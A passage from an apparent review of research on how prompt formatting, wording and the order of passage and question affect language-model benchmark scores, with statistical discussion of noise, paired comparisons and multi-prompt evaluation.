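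Romanou and colleagues call the sensitivity term an upper bound for this reason, but they assume that the noise is negligible. They ran Claude at a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick the most likely token at each step. In practice, this does not make the answers fully repeatable. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times with an identical prompt at a temperature of zero. On about 18% of the questions, the model was right in most of the runs but not all.

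### Large shifts on single questions

Researchers can tell a real effect on a single question from noise by repeating the runs. Meincke and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times per question with each of four zero-shot prompts. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question".

GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 percentage points higher with "Please" on one question and 63 points lower on another. With 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so shifts this large cannot be noise. The smaller shifts reported are less certain, because the researchers chose the 20 largest from 198 questions and did not correct for making so many comparisons.

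These shifts cancelled out across the whole test. GPT-4o's results with the two prompts did not differ significantly at any of the three pass marks, which required a correct answer in all 100 runs, at least 90, or at least 51. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate was 6.6 percentage points higher with "Please" at the lowest pass mark, but did not differ significantly at the other two. Although these prompts differ in wording rather than layout, they show how results like Gemma-2's can arise, where the average stays steady while individual answers change.

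The choice of pass mark also affected another of their comparisons. The standard prompt includes an instruction to reply "The correct answer is", followed by the answer. Removing this instruction lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by 8.6 percentage points when it had to answer a question correctly every time to pass. When a majority of correct answers was enough, the drop was only 1.5 points, which is not significant. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate fell by 12.1 points at the strictest pass mark but rose slightly at the majority mark. The instruction made the models more consistent without clearly increasing the number of questions they usually got right. A developer who asks each question once would see an effect between those at the two pass marks.

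### Which edits lowered accuracy

The table shows how much each edit in *Brittlebench* changed zero-shot accuracy, in points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Without edits, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it can probably score higher.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Small words deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 |
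| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Words split | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Random runs of spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spaces at both ends | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Line breaks at both ends | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Persona added | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Emotional plea added | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| Explanatory paraphrase added | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| Vocabulary reworded | −0.1 | −4.8 |
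| Syntax reworded | −0.4 | −5.7 |
| Free rewording | +0.1 | −4.6 |

Typos and missing words, which are not layout changes, did the most harm overall. The random runs of spaces are a borderline case. The program inserts up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, which can split words, and people don't lay out prompts that way. Only the spaces around punctuation and the three kinds of padding clearly leave the words intact, and these edits changed Claude's accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction.

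Every edit except padding, typos and deleted words lowered GPT-5's score by 3.6 to 5.7 points, whether the edit put spaces around the punctuation or reworded the whole question. Padding hardly lowered it at all. It is odd that such different edits had such similar effects. The shared drop could come from some other difference between those runs and the unedited run, but each version was run only once, so there is no way to check.

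Padding had much larger effects on the open models. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.5% to 62.0% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 66.4% to 59.8%. Spaces did not affect Qwen3-8B but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 5.4 points. Line breaks lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on Llama-3.1-70B but did not lower it on Llama-3.3-70B, a newer model of the same size. As with separators between examples, a character's effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

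Some of these losses may again come from scoring. With quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9% in zero-shot prompts and from 33.1% to 10.7% in few-shot prompts. Random guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, so a score of 10.7% suggests that many answers had no readable letter in the tag.

Tests with written answers had a similar problem. On HumanEval, the programming test, edits to words cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the damage into their programs, splitting variable names with stray spaces, so the code would not run even where its logic was right. Padding lowered HumanEval scores less, by 6.5 points for Qwen3-32B and 10.8 for Llama-3.3-70B. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, though the text of its answers showed no obvious damage. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by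 only 4.5 points.

Romanou and colleagues also found that a single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Line breaks and quotation marks at the ends of the prompt changed the zero-shot rankings most, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 with the original order, while spaces around punctuation changed them least, with a correlation of 0.91. But even a swap between two adjacent models counts as a change of ranking, and some of the models have similar scores, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 66.4% and 64.7% without edits. Running the same unedited test twice would also sometimes reorder the models. The researchers did not measure how often, so it is unclear how much of the 63% is due to the edits.

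Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, only slightly reduced the accuracy that Claude Opus 4.5 lost to typos, deleted small words and extra spaces. These edits lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without chain of thought (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%). The difference between these losses is statistically significant because the comparison covers about 248,000 answers, but a developer would hardly notice it.

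The same three kinds of edit led to smaller losses in this experiment than in the table, where the losses average about 5 points. The chain-of-thought analysis left out questions where the program could not find an answer. It also counted every question equally instead of averaging the six benchmarks, so unreadable answers are only one possible reason for the smaller losses.

### Testing a gap between two layouts

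When two layouts are tested on the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose the shop tries layouts A and B on the same 200 emails. Both layouts get 146 of the emails right, both get 34 wrong, only A gets 14 right, and only B gets 6 right. A scores 80% and B scores 76%, a gap of 4 points.

Miller recommends working with the difference on each question. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only A is right on email $i$, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they agree. The average difference $\bar{d}$ is $(14-6)/200 = 0.04$, and its standard error is

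$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}{n(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{20 - 200 \times 0.04^2}{200 \times 199}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, which is from about −0.4 to 8.4 points. It includes zero, so the shop cannot rule out that the layouts are equally good. A fair coin tossed 20 times would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time.

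If the shop treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of emails, the standard error would be 4.1 points. Pairing removes the uncertainty that comes from some emails being harder than others for both layouts. With 1,000 emails and the same proportions, the paired standard error would be 1.0 point, and the interval would run from about 2 to 6 points. An experiment can detect a 4-point difference in accuracy, but it needs more than 200 questions with one run of each.

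Averaging each question's score over $K$ runs also helps, because it divides the variance from run-to-run noise by $K$. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, using two runs per question instead of one cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and using four cuts it by half. More runs could never cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

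Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make the differences between questions larger. For example, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, noise between runs is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the smallest gap that an unpaired comparison with single runs can detect is about 11 points. Pairing the comparison and averaging over runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. A comparison of two layouts of one prompt should benefit at least as much, since the same model answers both times.

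If ten questions refer to one passage, a layout that makes the passage harder to use may lead to errors on all ten, so they do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test.

Comparing many layouts also exaggerates their differences, because chance will have raised the best score and lowered the worst. Messing calculates the expected gain from reporting only the best of $K$ results by multiplying the standard deviation of the noise by the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. For ten draws, the expected maximum is 1.54 and the expected minimum is −1.54. In the shop's test, a standard error of 2.2 points for the gap corresponds to about 1.6 points of noise per layout. With that much independent noise, the best and worst of ten equally good layouts would score nearly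 5 points apart on average. A spread of this size on a small test is therefore weak evidence that layout matters at all.

### Reporting results over many prompts

If one prompt gives an unreliable score, researchers can test several and report how the scores are distributed. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for this. They tested 20 models from 2023 or earlier on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. For most tasks, the top three models under the original instruction were not the top three over the whole set of instructions.

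They proposed different summaries for different purposes. A developer building one product can choose the prompt, so the maximum over prompts is the relevant number. The average over prompts is more useful to someone assessing a model in general. For a product in which users write their own prompts, they combined the two:

$$\text{combined score} = \text{max} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{max} - \text{average})\bigr).$$

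The choice of summary score can make a great difference. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B reached 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17% across instructions. The combined score multiplies the best accuracy by one minus the gap between the best and the average, which gives $0.74 \times (1 - 0.57)$, or about 0.32.

Most of the edits in that study changed words, but a few changed only punctuation. In one of these, replacing a final full stop with a colon raised the score of a model called Nous-Hermes from 4% to 65%. For the BIG-bench tasks, which made up most of the 39, the researchers required an exact match with the correct answer, so Hua and colleagues' objection to rigid scoring applies. The highest score among nearly 200 prompts or more, each tested on 100 questions, is also partly luck. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the winning prompt on new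 questions.

Testing hundreds of prompts is expensive, and *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) followed with a way to estimate the distribution of accuracy over prompts more cheaply. Messing's method uses a small pilot study to work out how many questions, prompts and runs to pay for. Leaving out the terms for judges and temperature, the variance of an average score over $N$ questions, $V$ prompts and $R$ runs is

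$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question} \times \text{prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much prompts raise or lower accuracy on all questions alike, and $\sigma^2_{\text{question} \times \text{prompt}}$ measures shifts that differ from question to question, like those in the Wharton study. Dividing by $NV$ nearly removes the question-specific shifts from the average. This is why prompts could account for only 2.7% of the variance in Messing's average MMLU scores but more than half of the variance in single answers in *Brittlebench*, where each changed answer counts in full.

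The formula also shows that adding questions does not reduce the prompt term. With a single prompt, a larger test narrows the confidence interval around a score that may be specific to that prompt. Messing demonstrated this with judges that compared pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

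A distribution over prompts still depends on which prompts are included. Messing includes only prompts that keep the task, the answer format and the scoring the same, while Romanou and colleagues include prompts full of typos. A study of layout would have to keep the wording fixed and use layouts that people use in practice.

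## Structured and unstructured versions of the same content

Current models usually do about as well with a structured prompt as with an unstructured one that has the same content. Two zero-shot studies tested this directly. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, gave four models the same sorting instructions in five formats, and Eliav (2026) gave five models the same rules and facts in four formats. Most differences were small or hard to distinguish from chance. The large differences appeared under particular conditions, such as a context of around 100,000 tokens or dozens of simultaneous rules, and no format was best throughout.

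Neither study tested prompts with scattered parts, so their findings apply to orderly text with or without headings, bullets and markup, but not to jumbled text like the second version of the shop's email prompt.

### Structure that comes with extra information

The common belief that structure helps may be due in large part to comparisons in which the structured prompt also contains more information. In *Less Back-and-Forth*, for example, Ghosh (2026) compared the answers ChatGPT, Claude and Grok gave to short "raw" prompts and to versions rewritten from a checklist. The checklist called for a role or rules, the context, and the form of the answer. On a quality scale from 0 to 8, answers to the rewritten prompts averaged 7.50 and answers to the raw prompts 5.67.

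The raw and structured prompts in Ghosh's appendix differ in content as well as structure, although Ghosh writes that the task content stayed the same and presents the gains as a benefit of structured prompting. The raw travel prompt is "Plan a vacation in Europe", while the rewritten one asks for a seven-day trip for two adults on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities and vegetarian food, and without driving. The raw coding prompt is "Generate code for user input", and its replacement asks for a Python program that checks whether a string is a palindrome. Coding had the largest gain, from 4.67 to 7.83, which is unsurprising because the raw prompt doesn't specify what the program should do.

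The rewritten prompts also have no headings or labelled parts. They are short paragraphs, like the raw prompts but longer, so the gain can't come from layout. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. There were only 24 answers per type of prompt, and the researchers scored them without hiding which prompt had produced each one. One of the four scores was for following the stated requirements, and the raw prompts stated almost no requirements.

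Reformatting a prompt can also change its wording in subtler ways. *EffGen* (2026), a paper on building agents from small models, recommends converting paragraphs of instructions into bullet points because small models lose track of requirements in long paragraphs. That may be true, but its conversion also extracts the verbs and their objects and shortens the text, so any gain could come from the shorter wording rather than the bullets.

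A structured prompt often requires a structured answer too, which again complicates scoring. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a comparison that failed for this reason. A strict prompt required answers that began with "Answer:", and a permissive one left the form open. The scoring program had a fallback rule for free text, which recovered 76 answers, all to permissive prompts. The rule raised the permissive prompt's accuracy by 8.5 points and left the strict prompt's unchanged. Without it, the program would have penalised the permissive prompt for the form of its answers, and the researchers decided they could not report a sound estimate with or without the rule.

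### The effect of detail and the effect of formatting

Çelebi and Penczynski avoided these problems by varying detail and formatting separately. They used codebooks, the instructions that researchers write for people who sort texts into categories. Their three codebooks came from experimental economics. One defines what counts as a promise in players' chat messages, and the other two define levels of strategic thinking in a voting game and in a set of coordination games. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label that two human annotators had agreed on. The test included 1,494 items for promises, 493 for the voting game and 851 for the coordination games.

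The minimal prompt described the categories in a line or so. The full prompt reproduced the codebook's definitions, its account of the experiment and, for the strategic tasks, the underlying theory. Both came in five formats:

- Markdown headings with bullets
- titles with bullets
- titles with prose paragraphs
- bullets without titles
- plain, unformatted text

Every format had the same text in the same order. The part of the prompt that specified the answer's JSON form was also the same, so unreadable answers are unlikely to explain any differences.

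The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for the minimal and full prompts, both written in Markdown. The last two columns count how often another format differed significantly from Markdown, out of 12 comparisons (four formats on three tasks).

| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games | Format effects, minimal prompt | Format effects, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 | 49.6 → 81.0 | 3 | 1 |
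| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 | 52.5 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 68.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 | 50.1 → 83.0 | 43.6 → 74.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 | 53.1 → 70.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 | 6 | 0 |

More detailed prompts raised accuracy by 16 to 34 points on the two strategic tasks. They made little difference on promises, probably because models can recognize a promise without instructions but need them to number levels of strategic thinking as economists do. Adding the codebook's 21 worked examples to the full prompt did help on promises, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy from 74% to 88%.

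Formatting rarely had a detectable effect. With the full codebook, only two of the 48 comparisons were significant, and they went in opposite directions. With the minimal prompt, 12 of the 48 were significant, half of them for Qwen 3.5 9B. The Markdown version, which used headings and bullets, did worse in eight of those 12.

Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that formatting matters mainly when a prompt leaves the task vague or the model is small. The first claim fits the table well. A clear definition settles many cases that would otherwise be ambiguous, and in ambiguous cases a small change in the prompt can easily change the model's answer. The second claim holds for the Qwen models but not for the GPT models, since GPT-5.4 had significant format effects in more comparisons than the smaller GPT model. Çelebi and Penczynski also write that formatting, framing and rewording had no significant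 effect on GPT-5.4, which is too strong, since four of its 24 format comparisons were significant.

The study could also have missed effects of a few percentage points. It used McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The researchers counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 times. If two formats disagreed in this way on 10% of the 493 voting-game messages, or 49 messages, the split would have to be about 37 to 12 to count as significant, a gap of 5 points. On the larger promise task, the gap would have to be about 3 points. The strict threshold makes sense with so many comparisons, but a developer might well care about 3 points. The main article reports how many format effects were significant but not how large they were.

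Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that these codebooks are also a favourable case. The codebooks define their categories precisely, and the messages come from games with fixed rules and a narrow vocabulary. Many real prompts are closer to the minimal version.

### From 10 to 160 rules

Eliav tested whether format matters more when a model has to follow many instructions at once, rather than choose one label as in a codebook prompt. Models wrote a short essay while obeying 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a range for the word count, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The rules appeared as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and a program checked whether the essay followed each one. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two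 Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Each model wrote 20 essays for every combination of format, number of rules and placement.

With 10 rules, the models obeyed all of them in 59% to 94% of essays. With 40 rules the range was 9% to 31%, and with 80 it was 0% to 2%, whatever the format. Eliav treats these near-zero scores as a floor that formatting can't raise. But they are this low partly because the measure counts only essays that obey every rule. A model that obeys each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, will obey all 80 in only $0.95^{80}$, or 1.7%, of its essays. When every format scores about zero, the measure can't show whether one is better than another.

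The share of individual rules obeyed is more informative. The table shows this share with Markdown minus the share with plain text, in points.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.5 | −1.1 | −0.7 | +5.1 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
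| Qwen 27B | +2.3 | −0.5 | +1.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 35B | +0.3 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.8 |

Most of these differences are negligible. The clearest trend is in Qwen 35B, which did increasingly better with plain text as the number of rules grew. For four of the models, prose and tables also made little difference, staying within 2.5 points of plain text with 40 and 80 rules.

Gemini was the exception. With 40 rules, its compliance was 18.1 points lower in prose than in plain text. With 80, it was 10.7 points lower in prose and 15.0 points lower in the table. When Eliav read the affected responses, many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private notes on checking the rules. Similarly, in tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4 32k often stopped before writing any code when its prompt was in JSON. In both cases, the format seems to have kept the model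 from delivering an answer. A developer using a model that does this needs to know about it, but it is not evidence that models in general follow rules less well in prose.

### System message or user message

Each set of rules went in either the system message or the user message. The rules came before the request for an essay in both cases, so the comparison changes the kind of message they are in but not their order.

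With 160 rules, moving them from the system message to the user message raised the share obeyed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no significant difference for Sonnet 5. Eliav also fitted curves to estimate where compliance begins to fall steeply. For Gemini, this point was at about 82 rules in the system message but only 46 in the user message. For Haiku, it was at 98 in the system message and 104 in the user message.

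Except for Sonnet 5, these effects are at least as large as the differences between Markdown and plain text at the same number of rules. However, they are less certain than they look. For 1.8 points to be significant, the confidence interval must have been calculated as if every rule check were a separate trial, but 160 checks come from the same essay, and an essay that breaks off early can fail dozens of rules at once. The larger effects may well be real, but the one for Qwen 27B is doubtful.

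The benefit of moving instructions also depended on the model in tests of *SlideGen* (2025), a system that turns scientific papers into slides. Moving the formatting instructions out of the system prompt and into a separate template block made GPT-5's output much more detailed, while GPT-4o's was detailed either way. The tests measured detail by counting lines of output, so they don't show whether the extra detail was correct.

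### Facts in a long context

In a second experiment, Eliav varied the format of the reference material instead of the instructions. The material covered the 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures described earlier. The models had to find single facts, such as the name of a system's star. Because a program had made up the facts, no model could have learned them in training, and guessing would almost never succeed. The context ranged from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Only Sonnet 5 and Gemini could take contexts longer than 128,000 tokens.

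The choice between a table, a list and prose made no practical difference to accuracy when models looked up facts in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. Every model answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly in every format.

Differences appeared in longer contexts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the five cases that Eliav reports in full.

| Model and nominal context length | Markdown | Plain | Prose | Table | Spread |
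|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 81.7 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 6.7 |

Prose was by far the worst format for Haiku but the best for Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens. Prose and tables were each best or tied for best in two of the five cases. These results contradicted both predictions Eliav wrote down before the experiment, that any structure would beat prose and that tables would beat every other format.

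Haiku's drop on plain text is the most striking result, and its cause is unknown. Length can't be the reason, because plain text was the shortest version. The slice labelled 128,000 tokens is about 94,000 tokens in plain text and 128,000 as a table. A general need for structure doesn't explain the drop either. Plain text kept each attribute on its own line and lost only the Markdown symbols, while prose put each entity's facts together in a paragraph and still tied for best. Something about that combination of model, format and length caused the drop, and no other model had one as large.

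The smaller gaps could be chance. Each percentage comes from 20 distinct questions, each asked three times, and Gemini's gaps amount to just three and four answers out of 60. If a model's three attempts at a question always gave the same result, each format would have only 20 independent results, and the difference between two formats would have a standard error of about 13 points. Haiku's gap would still be more than three standard errors from zero, but Sonnet 5's gap at 512,000 tokens would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero. The attempts do vary, and comparing the formats question by question would reduce the error, so 13 points is a pessimistic estimate. But picking the best and worst of four formats exaggerates the gap.

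The reversal in Gemini's ranking between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens is hard to trust because Eliav asked different questions at the two lengths. When Eliav asked the same 20 questions at both lengths, Gemini scored close to 100% with Markdown each time, so its apparent rise from 90% to 100% came from the change of questions. Eliav still attributes the reversal to length.

The paper's discussion also contradicts its figures in places. According to the discussion, the table was the worst or joint-worst format for Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens and for Gemini at 256,000, but it came second in one and tied for first in the other. The table was never the worst format in these five cases. The discussion also says plain text tied for best in three cases besides its win with Sonnet 5, but it did so in only one.

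### Refusals and token cost

With Markdown at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 got 20 of its 60 answers wrong, and about 15 of those were refusals in which it replied that it had insufficient information. When it answered, it was right about 40 times out of 45, or 89%, close to its overall score of 87% with plain text. Eliav concludes that plain text's advantage here came partly from fewer refusals and not just from better comprehension. These causes overlap, because a model may refuse when it has failed to find the fact. The distinction still matters in practice, because a developer can detect a refusal and try again but can't tell from the answer alone that a name is wrong.

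Refusals became much more common as contexts approached each model's limit. Eliav also asked questions that contained a false statement, such as a wrong diameter for a star. Haiku refused none of these at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. Sonnet 5 refused 79% at 512,000. The effect of format again depended on the model. At their longest contexts, Sonnet 5 and Gemini refused more often with Markdown and prose than with plain text and tables. The reverse was true of Haiku and Qwen 27B at shorter lengths.

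Plain text also used the fewest tokens for the same facts. Eliav combines token use and accuracy by dividing the share of correct answers by the number of tokens relative to plain text. For Haiku at 128,000 tokens, prose scores 0.71 and the table 0.63, though both had the same accuracy. The ratio is a poor guide when accuracies differ, because a format that halved both the tokens and the correct answers would score the same as the original. It is more sensible to compare token counts only among formats that are accurate enough. All four formats were accurate enough up to 64,000 tokens, so plain text was the best choice for these models and this kind of question.

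### Small models and different wordings

Format has much larger effects in very small models, but the best-known recent example changes far more than layout. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) introduced StateBench, a set of problems in which a model is given the starting values of several variables and a series of updates, and must work out the final values. Each problem appears in six forms, including computer code, spreadsheet edits, people moving between rooms and "magic numbers" hidden in a text.

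At the easiest level, every update repeats the variable's starting value, so the model only has to look it up. Small models (the smallest had 275 million parameters) chose the right answer from five options almost every time in the magic-number form, but did little better in the spreadsheet form than the 20% expected from guessing. Models with 7 billion parameters also handled long problems better in the magic-number form than in the spreadsheet form.

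These problems require only retrieval, so the gap can't come from a difference in how hard the underlying problem is. But the two forms use different names, values, sentences and filler text. A spreadsheet problem contains lines such as "Enter 8 in cell A1." The corresponding line in the other form is "One of the special magic numbers for hollow is: 9931280." A seven-digit number is unlikely to occur twice by accident, which may make it easier to find than an 8. The magic-number form also imitates RULER, an established test of long contexts, so the models may have been trained on similar sentences. Any of these differences could cause the gap, so StateBench can't isolate the effect of layout.

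The paper does show how much a benchmark's result can depend on the form of its problems. For pretrained models, the main results give the highest score over the six forms, so they reflect each model's best case. Four leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easier levels. The researchers don't break those results down by form, so it is unclear whether such models have any trouble with the spreadsheet version.

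Turning a list into prose also adds words, which creates a milder form of the same problem. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested nine models on equivalent instructions that required an exact count. A longer version of the instruction lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving the target to a later position lowered it by 18.2. If a prose version of a prompt does worse than a list, the cause may therefore be its length, its sentence structure or the position of a key word. This problem could affect Eliav's comparison of prose with Markdown. The comparison of Markdown with plain text is much less affected, because a program produced the plain version by deleting the markup.

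Wording does not always matter this much. When Çelebi and Penczynski translated their codebooks into Turkish or German and back, zero-shot accuracy changed by less than 1 point for all four models. Assigning labels defined in a long codebook is probably less sensitive to phrasing than exact counting, where a single slip makes the answer wrong.

### Shuffled text

Even the least structured prompts in these comparisons were in a sensible order. There is less evidence on disordered prompts, and it is older and inconsistent. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), researchers shuffled the arguments in puzzles built from several people's statements, expecting this to make the puzzles harder. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost the same on the shuffled puzzles, and GPT-4o scored higher.

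The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. GPT-4o could have scored higher on the shuffled puzzles without reasoning any better. It worked through the statements from top to bottom in the order given, and in one example the shuffled order happened to lead it to the right answer. It also answered "yes" less often after shuffling, and the correct answer to most of the puzzles was "no".

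*The Order Effect* (2025) found the opposite. Shuffling the input almost always lowered accuracy, and longer inputs were more affected. The models did better on short, clear questions such as those in MMLU, though reordering the answer options still tended to lower accuracy. The researchers suggest that shuffled text is unlike the text models learn from.

The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how much each sentence relies on its neighbours. A statement that names its speaker means the same thing anywhere in a puzzle, but a sentence that begins with "He" or "The next day" may lose its meaning when it moves. In that case, shuffling changes the content as well as the layout.

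## The order of instructions, context and question

Moving a whole part of a prompt, such as a passage, usually does not change its meaning, whereas shuffling sentences can break the links between them. Ok and Lee gave 21 language models reading tests, each with a passage, a question and four answer options. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.54% when it came after them.

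This gap of nearly 15 points is much larger than most effects of headings and bullets in zero-shot prompts. Ok and Lee attribute it to causal attention, which prevents a model from using the passage while it processes options that come before it. Their experiments support this explanation for small models that answer immediately, though the averages make some of the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the gap disappears when a stronger model reasons before it answers.

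### The gap on four reading tests

The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Both versions of the prompt ended with the same line asking for a letter from A to D. The researchers scored the answers by log-likelihood. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 39.1 | 32.9 | 6.2 |
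| SciQ (science questions) | 94.2 | 86.9 | 7.3 |
| RACE-M (middle-school English exams) | 74.3 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| RACE-H (high-school English exams) | 69.5 | 48.8 | 20.7 |

Every model was less accurate on average with the passage last, by 10.0 to 18.6 points. Within this range of sizes, the drop was no smaller for larger models. It was 10.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, which started from a higher accuracy and so could lose more.

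Ok and Lee suggest that the gap is larger on RACE because its passages are longer. But the tests also differ in how much the passage can help. Models can already answer many SciQ questions without the passage, and on LogiQA these small models did little better than guessing in either order, so the order could not affect accuracy as much.

### Three explanations

Ok and Lee first tested whether models are less accurate when the passage comes last because that order is less common in training text. They expected instruction tuning to strengthen this effect, so they compared nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The average accuracy gaps between the two orders were almost the same, at 14.7 and 14.1 points. Adding up to five solved examples to the passage-last prompt raised its accuracy by only 3.1 points.

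These tests do not rule out a learned preference for passage-first prompts. Exams and textbooks normally print the passage before the questions, so a base model could have learned this order before any instruction tuning. Its tuned version would inherit the preference, and the two would have similar gaps. Five examples may also be too few to overcome it, although they raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B by 11 points.

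Another possibility is that the model loses track of the options while it reads the passage. Earlier research had found that models often miss information in the middle of a long input, an effect known as "lost in the middle". But when Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat each option word for word, the models succeeded 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first, so they could usually still recall the options in either order.

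The passages averaged at most a few hundred words, so this result may not hold for very long prompts. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) tested models on questions whose answer was in one of several Wikipedia pages. In the longer inputs, accuracy was lower when the relevant page came earlier.

The third explanation is causal attention. If it is correct, the gap should disappear in models whose prompt tokens can attend to later text. Ok and Lee tested several such models, along with FalconMamba, which has no attention but still processes text from left to right.

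| Model | Prompt tokens can draw on later text | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 models with causal attention | no | 69.3 | 54.5 | 14.7 |
| FalconMamba-7B | no | 72.2 | 54.0 | 18.2 |
| Flan-T5, four sizes | yes | 68.0 | 65.7 | 2.3 |
| Dream-7B | yes | 77.6 | 78.0 | −0.4 |
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, six models | yes | 21.7 | 21.7 | 0.0 |

The last row is not evidence for any of the explanations. It covers older encoder-only models, built to fill in missing words, which scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that cannot do the task in either order cannot show a loss of accuracy when the order changes. Ok and Lee set aside some small Mamba models for this reason, yet they count the encoder-only models as support for their explanation.

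Flan-T5 and Dream are much better evidence because they can do the task. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder reads the whole prompt, with every token able to draw on every other, before its decoder writes the answer. Dream is a diffusion model, which fills in text over several rounds. If the gap came only from habits learned from training text, Dream should have one too, assuming it learned from similar text. FalconMamba's large gap suggests that the cause is reading from left to right in general, whether or not a model does so with attention.

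### Blocking and restoring access to the passage

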